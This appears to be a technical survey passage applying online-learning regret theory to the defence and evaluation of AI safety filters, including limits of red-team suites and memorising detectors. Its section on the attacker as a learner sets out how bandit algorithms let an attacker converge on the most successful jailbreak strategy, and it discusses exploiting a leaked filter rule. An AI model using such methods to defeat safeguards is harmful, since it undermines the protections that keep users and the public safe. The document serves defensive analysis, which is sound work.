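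The bar over $R$ marks the pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the action that is best on average over all possible runs. Arora and colleagues' formula for ordinary regret is a pseudo-regret. Expected regret compares the learner with the best action in each run, then averages over runs. Against an oblivious adversary, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for every loss sequence also bounds the expected regret. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that such a bound does not necessarily carry over to expected regret when the adversary is adaptive.

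Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions in every round. After the first toss, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the action that came up and 0 to the other in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's total loss is about 500. In every run, one of the actions would have lost nothing, so the expected regret is about 500. But each action's total loss, averaged over runs, is also about 500, so the pseudo-regret is about 0.

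EXP3's estimates can also be far off in a single run. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 usually records nothing for hundreds of rounds, and then a single loss of 1 counts as 1,000. The variant EXP3.P works with gains (1 minus the loss) and reserves a small share of the probability for trying all actions equally. It also adds a bonus of $\beta/p_{i,t}$ to every estimated gain, which favours rarely tried actions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an action's estimated total gain then falls short of its true total by no more than $\ln(1/\delta)/\beta$. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to abandon the best action because of a few unlucky draws. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) describes the bonus as a bias that controls the variance of the regret.

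Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of EXP3.P satisfies

$$R_T\le 5.15\sqrt{TK\ln K}+\sqrt{\frac{TK}{\ln K}}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The high-probability bound also holds against adaptive adversaries. Averaging it over all values of $\delta$ replaces the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ with 1 and gives a bound on the expected regret. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2,680, roughly four times EXP3's bound on the pseudo-regret. A developer who deploys a system only once has good reason to accept the larger constant, because low average regret across possible runs doesn't rule out very high regret in a single run.

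### What randomness is worth

The value of randomness also depends on what the learner's result is compared with. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, study algorithms that must answer requests one at a time. They use the competitive ratio, which is roughly the algorithm's cost divided by the adversary's own cost of answering the same requests. In paging, for example, a fast memory holds $K$ pages. A request for any other page costs 1, and the algorithm must then decide which page to remove. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish three adversaries:

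| Adversary | When it chooses requests | How it answers them itself | What randomness can do for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Before the game | Optimally, knowing the whole list | Reduce the ratio greatly |
| Adaptive online | After seeing earlier answers | One at a time, without hindsight | At best reduce the ratio to its square root |
| Adaptive offline | After seeing earlier answers | Optimally, at the end | Nothing |

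For paging with $K=100$, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio below 100, while a randomised one achieves about 5.2 against an oblivious adversary. Randomness does not help against an adaptive offline adversary. If no deterministic algorithm can achieve a given ratio, the adversary has a single strategy that defeats them all. That strategy also defeats any randomised algorithm, because a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones.

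Ben-David and colleagues show that if one randomised algorithm has competitive ratio $c$ against an adaptive online adversary and another has ratio $d$ against an oblivious one, then some deterministic algorithm has ratio $cd$. In the paging example, $cd$ must be at least 100 and $d$ can be 5.2, so $c$ is at least 19. These theorems concern a single algorithm that answers requests in sequence. *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* (Boyar, Ellen and Larsen, 2020) shows that the result on adaptive offline adversaries need not hold in a distributed setting.

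These results are consistent with Hedge's guarantee, because regret compares the learner with one fixed action, whereas the competitive ratio compares it with the best sequence of answers. In the ten-filter example, someone with hindsight could have stopped every attack by switching filters. As the number of messages grows, neither a defence that redraws its filter and loses 10% of the time nor a predictable one that loses every time therefore has a finite competitive ratio. Regret distinguishes the two defences, because any fixed filter would have lost at most about 10% of the time against a similar mix of attacks.

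### Holding an action for a whole batch

The bounds so far all concern ordinary regret, which holds the attacker's moves fixed. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that this makes EXP3's bound against "adaptive" adversaries easy to misread. A bound on policy regret requires restricting the attacker, usually to bounded memory, where the losses in a round depend only on the current action and the $m$ before it.

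Arora and colleagues wrap an existing bandit algorithm in a loop that divides the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$. At the start of each batch, the algorithm picks an action, and the loop plays it $\tau$ times. The loop then passes the average loss back to the algorithm as if it were the loss from a single round.

Now suppose that the learner had played $y$ throughout one batch. After the first $m$ rounds of that batch, the attacker remembers only $y$, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played $y$ since the start of the game. The benchmarks for ordinary regret and policy regret can therefore differ only in the first $m$ rounds of each batch, or about $mT/\tau$ rounds in total. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

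$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{mT}{\tau}+\tau,$$

where the last term allows for an incomplete batch at the end.

If $R(J)=CJ^q$, the first term equals $CT^q\tau^{1-q}$. It grows with the batch length $\tau$, because longer batches give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, while the second term shrinks. For a fixed memory $m$, both terms are of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$ when $\tau$ is proportional to $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$. EXP3 has $q=1/2$, so the batch length is of order $T^{1/3}$ and the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove lower bounds that match this rate up to logarithmic factors.

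The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With ten actions, a memory of five rounds and batches of 130, EXP3's bound allows about 116,000 excess losses in a million rounds, or 12%. This falls to about 1.2% after a billion rounds with batches ten times as long. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker has bounded memory, which a human attacker who keeps notes does not.

A defender can also have low policy regret while most attacks succeed. Suppose the defender has ten filters, and the attacker can see which one handled the last message and always sends the attack that beats it. The attacker needs to remember only one round. Any filter the defender keeps using will fail almost every time, so a defender who keeps one has almost no policy regret. Choosing a filter at random for each message would fail only one time in ten, but the benchmark doesn't include that option unless the defender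 adds it as an eleventh action.

### The attacker as the learner

The learner in these theorems can also be the attacker. Suppose the model and its filters stay the same, and the attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt, choosing among $K$ strategies that each have a fixed probability of success. EXP3's bound covers every environment, including stationary ones like this, so after $T$ attempts an attacker using EXP3 has an expected success rate within $\sqrt{2K\ln K/T}$ of the best strategy's. Applying the bound to attacks on AI models is an inference.

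Suppose one of ten strategies succeeds 30% of the time and the other nine succeed 5% of the time. A frozen list that divides 5,000 attempts equally among them would average 375 successes, a rate of 7.5%. The best strategy alone would average 1,500. EXP3 would average at most 480 fewer than that, so at least 1,020, or about 20%.

The bound is only an upper limit on how long the attacker might need, so a defender can't rely on it for a delay. After 500 attempts it allows a regret of 152, but always using the best strategy would produce only 150 successes on average, so the bound doesn't guarantee the attacker any successes. Yet 500 attempts are enough for a much simpler attacker to probably find the best strategy, by trying each one 50 times and then sticking with the most successful. The chance that any weaker strategy equals or beats the best one in this trial is below 2%. Over 5,000 attempts,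 this attacker expects at least 1,370 successes.

The attacker's task is easier when the environment is stationary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which always choose the action whose success rate could still plausibly be the highest. In a stationary environment, the pseudo-regret of these algorithms grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In the example, one version has a bound of about 3,000 after a million attempts, compared with 6,800 for EXP3. After 100 million attempts, the bounds are about 4,000 and 68,000.

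The average success rate across a suite's techniques is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who can make many attempts will succeed. In the example the average is 7.5%, but the attacker's rate approaches that of the best technique, 30%. It can go higher if the attacker invents a strategy outside the ten. But the attacker must be able to tell which attempts succeeded, and the developer may block the account long before attempt 5,000. If the developer changes the defence instead, EXP3's bound still applies, but the best fixed strategy may succeed less often.

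### Failures that cannot be undone

Regret can grow more slowly than $T$ and still become large. Over a million rounds with ten actions, Hedge's bound allows up to 1,073 more failures than the best fixed action would have had. That is only about 0.1% of rounds, but if 1,000 excess failures each have a 1% chance of doing irreparable damage, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000.

Plaut and colleagues object that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. It never sees the payoffs, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the learner asks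 for help in a shrinking share of them.

In general, a learner that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the possible inputs into regions, so that asking about one region gives no information about the others. A learner that asks too rarely must guess in most regions. With a million rounds and 10,000 regions, each wrong guess in their construction can carry a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 20,000. A learner that guesses wrong half the time then has only about a 1 in 270,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

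They also give an algorithm that succeeds if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable under standard assumptions. It runs a version of Hedge and asks for help when an input is far from those it has already asked about. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if $n$ numbers describe each input, the regret is $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million rounds, $n=1$ gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, while $n=10$ gives a regret of about 0.5 and 720,000 questions. Describing a prompt to a language model probably takes far more than ten numbers, so the guarantee would be of little practical use there.

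The result also depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, the assumption that an action the mentor would take for one input is almost as good for a similar input. Attackers often disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Unless the similarity measure separates the disguised request from harmless ones, the learner will treat it as familiar and won't ask for help.

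## Lower bounds when the attacker reacts

The batching guarantee covers only attackers with bounded memory. If the attacker can remember everything, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than $T$. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary whose losses depend only on the learner's first action.

### One reply that decides every later round

For any learner, let $y$ be an action it chooses in round 1 with probability $p>0$. The adversary gives every action a loss of 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, it gives every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise.

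The learner's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, which Arora and colleagues round to $pT$. A learner who had played any other action throughout would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also $p(T-1)$. The ordinary regret is 0, because all actions have the same loss within each round.

Learning can't help here because the learner makes the only choice that matters before it sees any loss. If there are ten actions, choosing the first one at random reduces $p$ to 1/10, but the adversary can respond by punishing every first action except the one the learner is least likely to choose. The learner then loses at least 90% of the rounds after the first in expectation, whereas it would have lost none of them by starting with the spared action.

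To apply this to an AI model (again an inference), suppose one possible first reply reveals the exact rule the model's filter uses. An attacker succeeds with every message after learning the rule and with none otherwise. If the model gives the revealing reply 5% of the time, the attacker averages 50 successes in the next 1,000 messages, compared with none against a model that never gives it. But if a tester starts each candidate model at message 40 of a transcript in which the leak occurred, every candidate behind the same filter fails, including any that would never have leaked the rule. The test misses the difference between the candidates, which is how often their first reply reveals the rule.

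In practice, the developer can end the attacker's advantage from a leaked rule by replacing the rule. Arora and colleagues compare bounded memory to an older condition, under which the environment lets a learner recover quickly from its mistakes. Replacing the rule allows that kind of recovery if the developer notices the leak, but it can't undo disclosures such as stolen customer data.

Policy regret can grow linearly even if the adversary doesn't permanently punish one early mistake. Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary who follows EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing uniformly, so with ten actions it loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely. If the learner had stuck to one action, the same calculations would have lowered that action's probability, and the learner's total loss would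 have grown more slowly than $T$. An attacker who concentrates on whichever defence is most common behaves similarly.

### What it costs to change defences

An adversary with bounded memory cannot punish the learner permanently for a past action, but learning can still be slow. Suppose the adversary fixes all the losses in advance, then adds 1 to the learner's loss each time the learner changes its action. The added loss depends on the previous action, so this adversary has a memory of one round. For a developer, the added loss might represent the cost of testing and deploying a different filter.

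*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that when a learner is penalized for switching actions, its regret under bandit feedback must grow at least as fast as $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. With the same penalty but full information, known algorithms keep regret to the order of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use two actions to explain the trade-off behind the exponent 2/3. One action is always better by a small gap $\varepsilon$, but both losses rise and fall together in a random walk. A learner who stays with one action sees only the walk, so it has to switch to compare the actions. The walk's latest step, typically of size 1, adds noise to each comparison. Detecting the gap therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches, each of which adds 1 to the learner's loss. A learner who switches less often has to guess which action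 is better, and a wrong guess adds $\varepsilon T$. The adversary makes these two amounts equal by choosing $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$, so the learner loses an amount of order $T^{2/3}$ either way. With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01, and the learner either switches about 10,000 times or incurs a similar amount of excess loss.

The random walk, however, doesn't keep the losses between 0 and 1, because after a million steps of size 1 it is typically about 1,000 away from its starting point. To stay in range, it would need steps of about 0.001, which are too small to hide a gap of 0.01. Independent noise in each round would stay in range, but then the learner could find the gap by averaging many rounds of one action, switching once and averaging the other.

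Dekel and colleagues solve this with a multi-scale random walk. The shared level of the losses in round $t$ is the level in some earlier round $\rho(t)$ plus fresh noise:

$$W_t=W_{\rho(t)}+\xi_t.$$

Changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to a 0 gives $\rho(t)$. Round 180 is 10110100 in binary, so its predecessor is round 176, and the chain continues through 160 and 128 to 0. The level in round 180 is therefore the sum of four noise terms, compared with 180 in an ordinary random walk. In a million rounds, no level is the sum of more than 20 terms, which keeps the losses in range with high probability. Each switch also separates at most 20 rounds from their predecessors, so it gives the learner only a few useful comparisons.

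The theorem is more informative about how fast regret grows than about how large it is. Its explicit lower bound, $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$, is only about 6 for two actions and a million rounds. The roughly $T^{2/3}$ growth also depends on how the losses in different rounds are related. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that if the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner needs only on the order of $\log\log T$ switches to keep its regret close to $\sqrt{T}$. An attacker who repeats the same mix of attacks at a steady pace therefore doesn't force $T^{2/3}$ growth, but one whose attacks get better and worse over time against all filters at once might.

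### When seeing every loss is not enough

Full information loses its advantage once the attacker remembers two actions. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this by delaying the previous game by one round. If $\ell_t$ is the loss before the switching charge, the new loss is

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\mathbf{1}\{x_{t-1}\neq x_{t-2}\},$$

where the last term is 1 if the learner switched and 0 if it didn't. The current action $x_t$ doesn't appear on the right, so every action has the same loss. A learner with full information sees the same number $K$ times and knows no more than a bandit learner, so its regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$. The original proof lets losses drift out of a fixed range, but halving the losses and using Dekel and colleagues' sequence gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1.

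A developer who runs every filter on every message has full information only about the messages that arrived, and can't tell from the results which message would have arrived if another filter had been in use earlier.

The table shows how policy regret grows for a fixed number of actions, omitting logarithmic factors. The number in brackets is how many rounds it takes for the average regret to fall to 0.01, ignoring constants.

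| Attacker | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $T^{1/2}$ (10,000) | $T^{1/2}$ (10,000) |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | $T^{1/2}$ (10,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (1,000,000) |
| Bounded memory of two or more actions | $T^{2/3}$ (1,000,000) | $T^{2/3}$ (1,000,000) |
| Unbounded memory | $T$ (never) | $T$ (never) |

For a general adversary with a memory of one action, the bandit rate is also $T^{2/3}$. Under full information, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could only show that the rate lies between $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{2/3}$. The difference between these rates widens as the regret target gets stricter. Reaching an average regret of 0.001 takes a million rounds at $T^{1/2}$ and a billion at $T^{2/3}$.

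Human attackers who keep notes and share what works belong in the last row of the table. A language model attacker has limited memory if its context holds only recent messages and it cannot save anything elsewhere, but that limit may be too large to help. If its memory covers 200 rounds and the defender has ten actions, the bound for batched EXP3 with the best batch length still allows about 400,000 excess losses in a million rounds.

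### Two kinds of regret that conflict

A defender cannot always keep both kinds of regret low. It is possible in the game described earlier, where alternating between two actions gave low ordinary regret and repeating one gave low policy regret, because a learner who plays $a,a,b,b$ over and over has low regret of both kinds. But *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* also gives a version in which no learner can do this. In that version, only a repeated $a$ lowers the losses: if the learner's last two actions were both $a$, playing $a$ again has a loss of ½ and playing $b$ has a loss of 0. After any other pair, both actions have a loss of 1.

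Playing $b$ at the right moment lowers that round's loss by ½, but the loss is then 1 in each of the next two rounds. A learner with low policy regret must therefore play $a$ in nearly every round, for a total loss of about $T/2$. Its ordinary regret is also about $T/2$, because with the history held fixed, $b$ would have had a loss of 0 in nearly every round.

A learner with low ordinary regret must play $b$ almost every time $b$ has a loss of 0. That can happen in at most one round out of three, so the learner loses at least about $2T/3$ in total. Playing $a$ throughout would have lost $T/2$, so the policy regret is at least about $T/6$.

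This adversary is an odd model of an attacker, because it doesn't penalize the defender whenever $b$ follows two $a$'s, and someone who only wants attacks to succeed has no reason to do that. Arora and colleagues also doubt that such sequences arise when the opponent pursues its own interests. The adversary in the linear lower bound is more realistic, since an attacker who exploits a leaked filter rule takes every success available.

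### Whole conversations as moves

Each reply in a conversation affects which situations come next, and a Markov game can represent this. In each of $T$ episodes, a learner and an opponent move through $H$ steps among $S$ states, and both players' choices influence the next state. The learner's policy specifies what it does at every step in every state. To model attacks, we can treat a conversation as an episode and the text so far as the state, although the theorists do not do this themselves.

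*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that policy regret is again linear in the worst case if the opponent has unbounded memory. Bounding the memory is not enough to make learning efficient if the opponent can change how it responds over time. Even an oblivious opponent that switches among a small set of policies can make the number of episodes needed for learning grow exponentially with the length of the game.

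Even if the opponent's response rule never changes and depends only on the learner's current policy, the policy regret can be of order $\min\{T,|\Pi|\}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available to the learner. With two actions, five steps and ten states, there are $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{15}$, so the regret can keep growing linearly for longer than any real system will run. The opponent can react in completely different ways to two policies that differ in a single state, so the learner learns nothing about one by trying the other. Seeing the opponent's strategy after each episode doesn't help the learner.

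Nguyen-Tang and Arora reduce regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ by assuming that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies agree at a given state and step, a consistent opponent acts the same way there against both. The learner can therefore learn the opponent's reactions state by state. This rate is compatible with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound because that bound relies on losses that vary over time, whereas a consistent opponent follows one unchanging rule.

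Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves a similar result for games in which the learner cannot see the full state, and mentions as a motivation attackers who probe a cybersecurity system and adapt to it. The result assumes that the opponent's responses change smoothly as the learner's policy changes, and that its memory is bounded or fades geometrically. The algorithm keeps one policy for a long stretch of episodes and ignores the first few, while the opponent is still adjusting. It ends the stretch early if the results contradict the model that made the policy look good.

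An attacker who plans ahead can violate consistency, which Nguyen-Tang and Arora consider natural for an opponent who is strategic and not merely malicious. Suppose two models respond identically to the first two messages of an attack, but at the third message one is vulnerable to role-play and the other to a request in a rare language. An attacker who knows this would choose a different second message for each model to set up the third, even though the models behave identically up to that point. This also violates Arora's smoothness condition, because that condition too compares the learner's behaviour at the same step.

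An automated attacker that starts every conversation from scratch and responds only to the text in that conversation satisfies consistency, because the model's behaviour elsewhere cannot affect what it does. A defence that learns well against such an attacker in testing may not learn well against people who compare results across conversations.

### Sampled inputs and worst-case sequences

Some lower bounds in online learning don't depend on an adversary who reacts. The lower bound for threshold classification is a common example. In each round, the learner sees a number $x_t$ between 0 and 1, predicts its label and then learns the correct one. The correct label is 1 if $x_t$ is at or below an unknown threshold and 0 if it is above. A filter that gives each message a suspicion score and allows only those below a cut-off has this form.

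Suppose the adversary starts with ½ and chooses its label by tossing a coin. If the label is 1, the threshold must be at least ½, so the next number is ¾. If it is 0, the next number is ¼. The adversary keeps choosing the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold. Every label is a coin toss, so any learner gets about 500 of 1,000 wrong, yet some threshold fits all 1,000 labels.

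The adversary is oblivious. It never looks at a prediction, so it could toss all the coins and write the numbers and labels in a file before the game.

The learner does much better if the numbers are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It has to guess only when a new number falls between the largest number labelled 1 so far and the smallest labelled 0. In round $t$ the chance of this is at most $2/t$, so a learner that guesses at random in those cases makes on average at most about seven mistakes in 1,000 rounds.

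Two measures of a class of rules describe this difference. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives the smaller of two numbers a 0 and the larger a 1. The Littlestone dimension lets each point depend on the labels of the earlier ones. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of points in which every path of labels is fitted by some rule in the class. For thresholds it is infinite, because the halving can go on forever.

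A finite VC dimension is enough to learn from independent samples. Learning from arbitrary sequences requires a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, and *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is then of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) point out in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* that the same condition applies to oblivious and adaptive adversaries if nothing else restricts them. The threshold example therefore shows how much worse a carefully written file can be for the learner than a random sample, but it is not evidence that reacting helps the attacker.

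The infinite dimension also depends on infinitely precise numbers. A score stored in 32 bits has about 4 billion possible values, so the halving stops after roughly 32 rounds. Filters that combine many such inputs give the adversary more rounds.

In classification, an adversary can gain from reacting when the learner gets less feedback. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) studies learners who choose among $k$ labels when some rule in the class is always right. If the learner sees the correct label after each round, oblivious and adaptive adversaries can force the same number of mistakes. If it learns only whether its own answer was right, an adaptive adversary can force about $k$ times as many mistakes as an oblivious one in some problems. The paper's examples use a broader kind of class than ordinary sets of rules, and it leaves open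 whether ordinary ones can produce the same gap.

### Attackers who cannot aim precisely

The halving strategy works because the adversary can place the next number inside a tiny interval. Smoothed online learning prevents this by making the adversary draw each input from a distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of some base distribution. If the base is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and $\sigma=0.01$, an interval of width $w$ has probability at most $100w$. After ten halvings, the adversary can place a number in the remaining interval less than 10% of the time, and after twenty, less than 0.01% of the time.

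For a class with VC dimension $d$, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{Td\ln(T/\sigma)}$, up to constants. The first proofs covered only adversaries who choose their distributions in advance. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) explains that the usual argument replaces one sample with another, which changes all the later distributions if the adversary reacts. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) overcomes this and shows that regret against an adaptive smoothed adversary is nearly the same as when learning from independent samples.

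Attackers don't have to be smooth in any useful sense, since they can send exactly the message they want as often as they like. Formally, any attacker who sends 1,000-token messages from a vocabulary of 100,000 is smooth relative to the uniform distribution over all such messages, with $\sigma=100{,}000^{-1000}$. Because $\sigma$ appears only inside a logarithm, the bound for a million rounds and a VC dimension of $d=1$ is about 107,000, or 11% of the rounds. But the bound exceeds the number of rounds once $d$ reaches 87, and a neural-network filter is likely to have a far larger VC dimension.

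A more natural base would be the distribution of real messages, which nobody knows exactly. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) shows that predicting probabilities can be harder when the learner doesn't know the base. Its upper bound is weaker for adaptive adversaries than for oblivious ones.

The attacker can be limited in ways other than a density bound. In a framework that goes back to *Online Learning* (2011), the attacker draws each input from any distribution in a given set. The inputs are ordinary samples if the set contains only one distribution, and the attacker is unrestricted if it contains all of them. Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which sets allow a learner's average regret to approach zero.

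The answer depends on the regions where two rules in the class disagree, such as the interval between two possible cut-offs in the threshold example. The halving strategy keeps hurting the learner only while some allowed distribution puts substantial probability on the remaining interval. For a class with finite VC dimension and an oblivious adversary, learning is possible exactly when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a limit on how many times the adversary can divide the rules using regions to which some allowed distribution gives probability at least $\varepsilon$. Adaptive adversaries can exploit more complicated regions. For some classes with VC dimension 1, a learner can succeed against every oblivious adversary from a given set but not against every adaptive one.

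For linear classifiers the two conditions are the same, although learning may be slower against an adaptive adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe count the last layer of a neural network as an example, so the result should cover a safety filter that applies a linear rule to a model's fixed internal features. Whether such a filter can learn would then depend on which distributions of messages attackers can produce, not on whether they react. People who copy published prompts may produce a narrow enough range of messages for the filter to learn. The condition is meant to exclude attackers who search for messages close to the filter's boundary. The filter also needs the correct label after every message, which it does not get when an attack goes unnoticed.

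*Learning with Simulators* (2026) restricts the whole sequence of inputs rather than each round separately. It assumes that an approximate simulator of the adversary exists. This allows inputs in different rounds to depend strongly on one another, but the paper does not allow adversarial labels in general. An attacking language model might meet the simulator assumption if the defender can run a similar model with similar instructions. A defender who doesn't know the instructions, or who faces a person, has no obvious way to build the simulator.

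## What a fixed sample of attacks supports, and how reuse weakens it

Any frozen suite gives a lower bound on the best attacker's success. The strictest assumption about attackers is that each message is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a suite drawn from the same distribution also gives an upper bound on how often such attacks succeed.

### What 1,000 failed attacks show

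Suppose a tester draws $n$ attacks from a distribution in which a random attack succeeds with probability $p$, and all of them fail. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound $p_u$ is the success rate at which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a particular side effect. The approximation $3/n$ works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For $n=1{,}000$, the exact bound is 0.299% and the approximation gives 0.3%. If the true rate were above the exact bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

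An attacker with enough attempts can still easily break a system on which only 0.3% of attacks succeed. A set of 1,000 attacks from the same distribution would include at least one success 95% of the time, and a million would produce about 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need to run about 58,000 attacks without a single success.

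*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that clean results are good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as one that fails 1% of the time. But a model that fails 0.05% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one that fails 0.1% of the time, so a clean run barely helps to tell those two apart.

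Testers can learn more from a small suite by measuring how close each attack came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query draws a harmful answer. They transform the ten highest estimates so that these should fall close to a straight line, then extend the line to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse experiments simulate attackers who do not adapt.

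### Independence, the judge and the distribution

Attacks in a suite are rarely independent, because many are variations on the same request or technique. The MLCommons benchmark, for example, applies each of its techniques to the same 264 requests. If attacks come in families of $m$ and the results within a family have correlation $\rho$, a standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 attacks count as about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

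Several answers to one prompt are not independent trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users, from those figures. One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average success rate of a single attempt, but not to certify individual prompts. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the first answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 answers for only 92.5% of prompts.

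A red-teamer who sends 100 messages in a live attack, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. Still, one failed campaign can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test that distinguishes a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

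The judge also has to detect successful attacks. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of violating answers on human-labelled examples. If a judge misses that share at random, the bound for 1,000 attacks rises from 0.30% to 0.36%. If it systematically misses one type of success, the test gives no bound for that type.

The hardest assumption to justify is that future attacks will come from the same distribution as the suite. Attackers may almost always send a kind of message that is very rare in the suite, and the model may fail only on that kind. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. On a word-based scale, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. Most of the users were not attacking anything, so this difference doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attackers. A more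 relevant comparison would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

### A defence that only memorises the suite

A perfect score on a public suite can't support a claim about the worst case. To see why, let $S$ be the suite and $M$ a model with no protection. The defence $D_S$ refuses any message that exactly matches an item in $S$ and passes every other message to $M$.

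This defence has an attack success rate of 0% on $S$, even if $S$ contains a million attacks. On any message that isn't a word-for-word copy of an attack in $S$, it behaves exactly like the unprotected model $M$. If 60% of other attacks succeed against $M$, then 60% also succeed against $D_S$, and an attacker may need to change only one character of a listed attack to get past the blocklist.

The $3/n$ bound fails here because it assumes the defence was fixed before the tester drew the attacks, whereas the developer built $D_S$ from those attacks. A defence that blocks every possible attack would also score 0%, so the score alone can't distinguish it from $D_S$. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know how the developer built the defence or test it on attacks the developer has not seen.

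Training a detector on public attacks can have a similar effect to giving it a blocklist. *GuardNet* (2026) tested a widely used detector, protectai-v2, on two sets. On one that overlaps with public data, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 1.000, the maximum. On 200 examples new to the detector, the score was 0.000 because it caught no attacks. *GuardNet* attributes the drop to memorisation. The two sets may also pose different tasks, since a detector built to spot injected instructions need not flag a plainly worded harmful request.

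Such overlap is probably common. *Gate AI* (2026), a report on a commercial detector, says well-known public injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of every detector built on a modern language model. The report doesn't measure how much this raises scores.

Developers can check for overlap between training data and test attacks, but a search for identical prompts rules out only the crudest form of memorisation. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, found that one training set used for comparison shared topics with the test attacks but no exact prompts. A model trained on such a set could still learn to refuse a topic or a turn of phrase. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tests for this by giving defended models ordinary reasoning tasks, because a defence that has learned to react to the topics of its training attacks may disrupt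 harmless work on unfamiliar subjects. This kind of learning may help explain why some defences trained on known attacks later failed against new ones.

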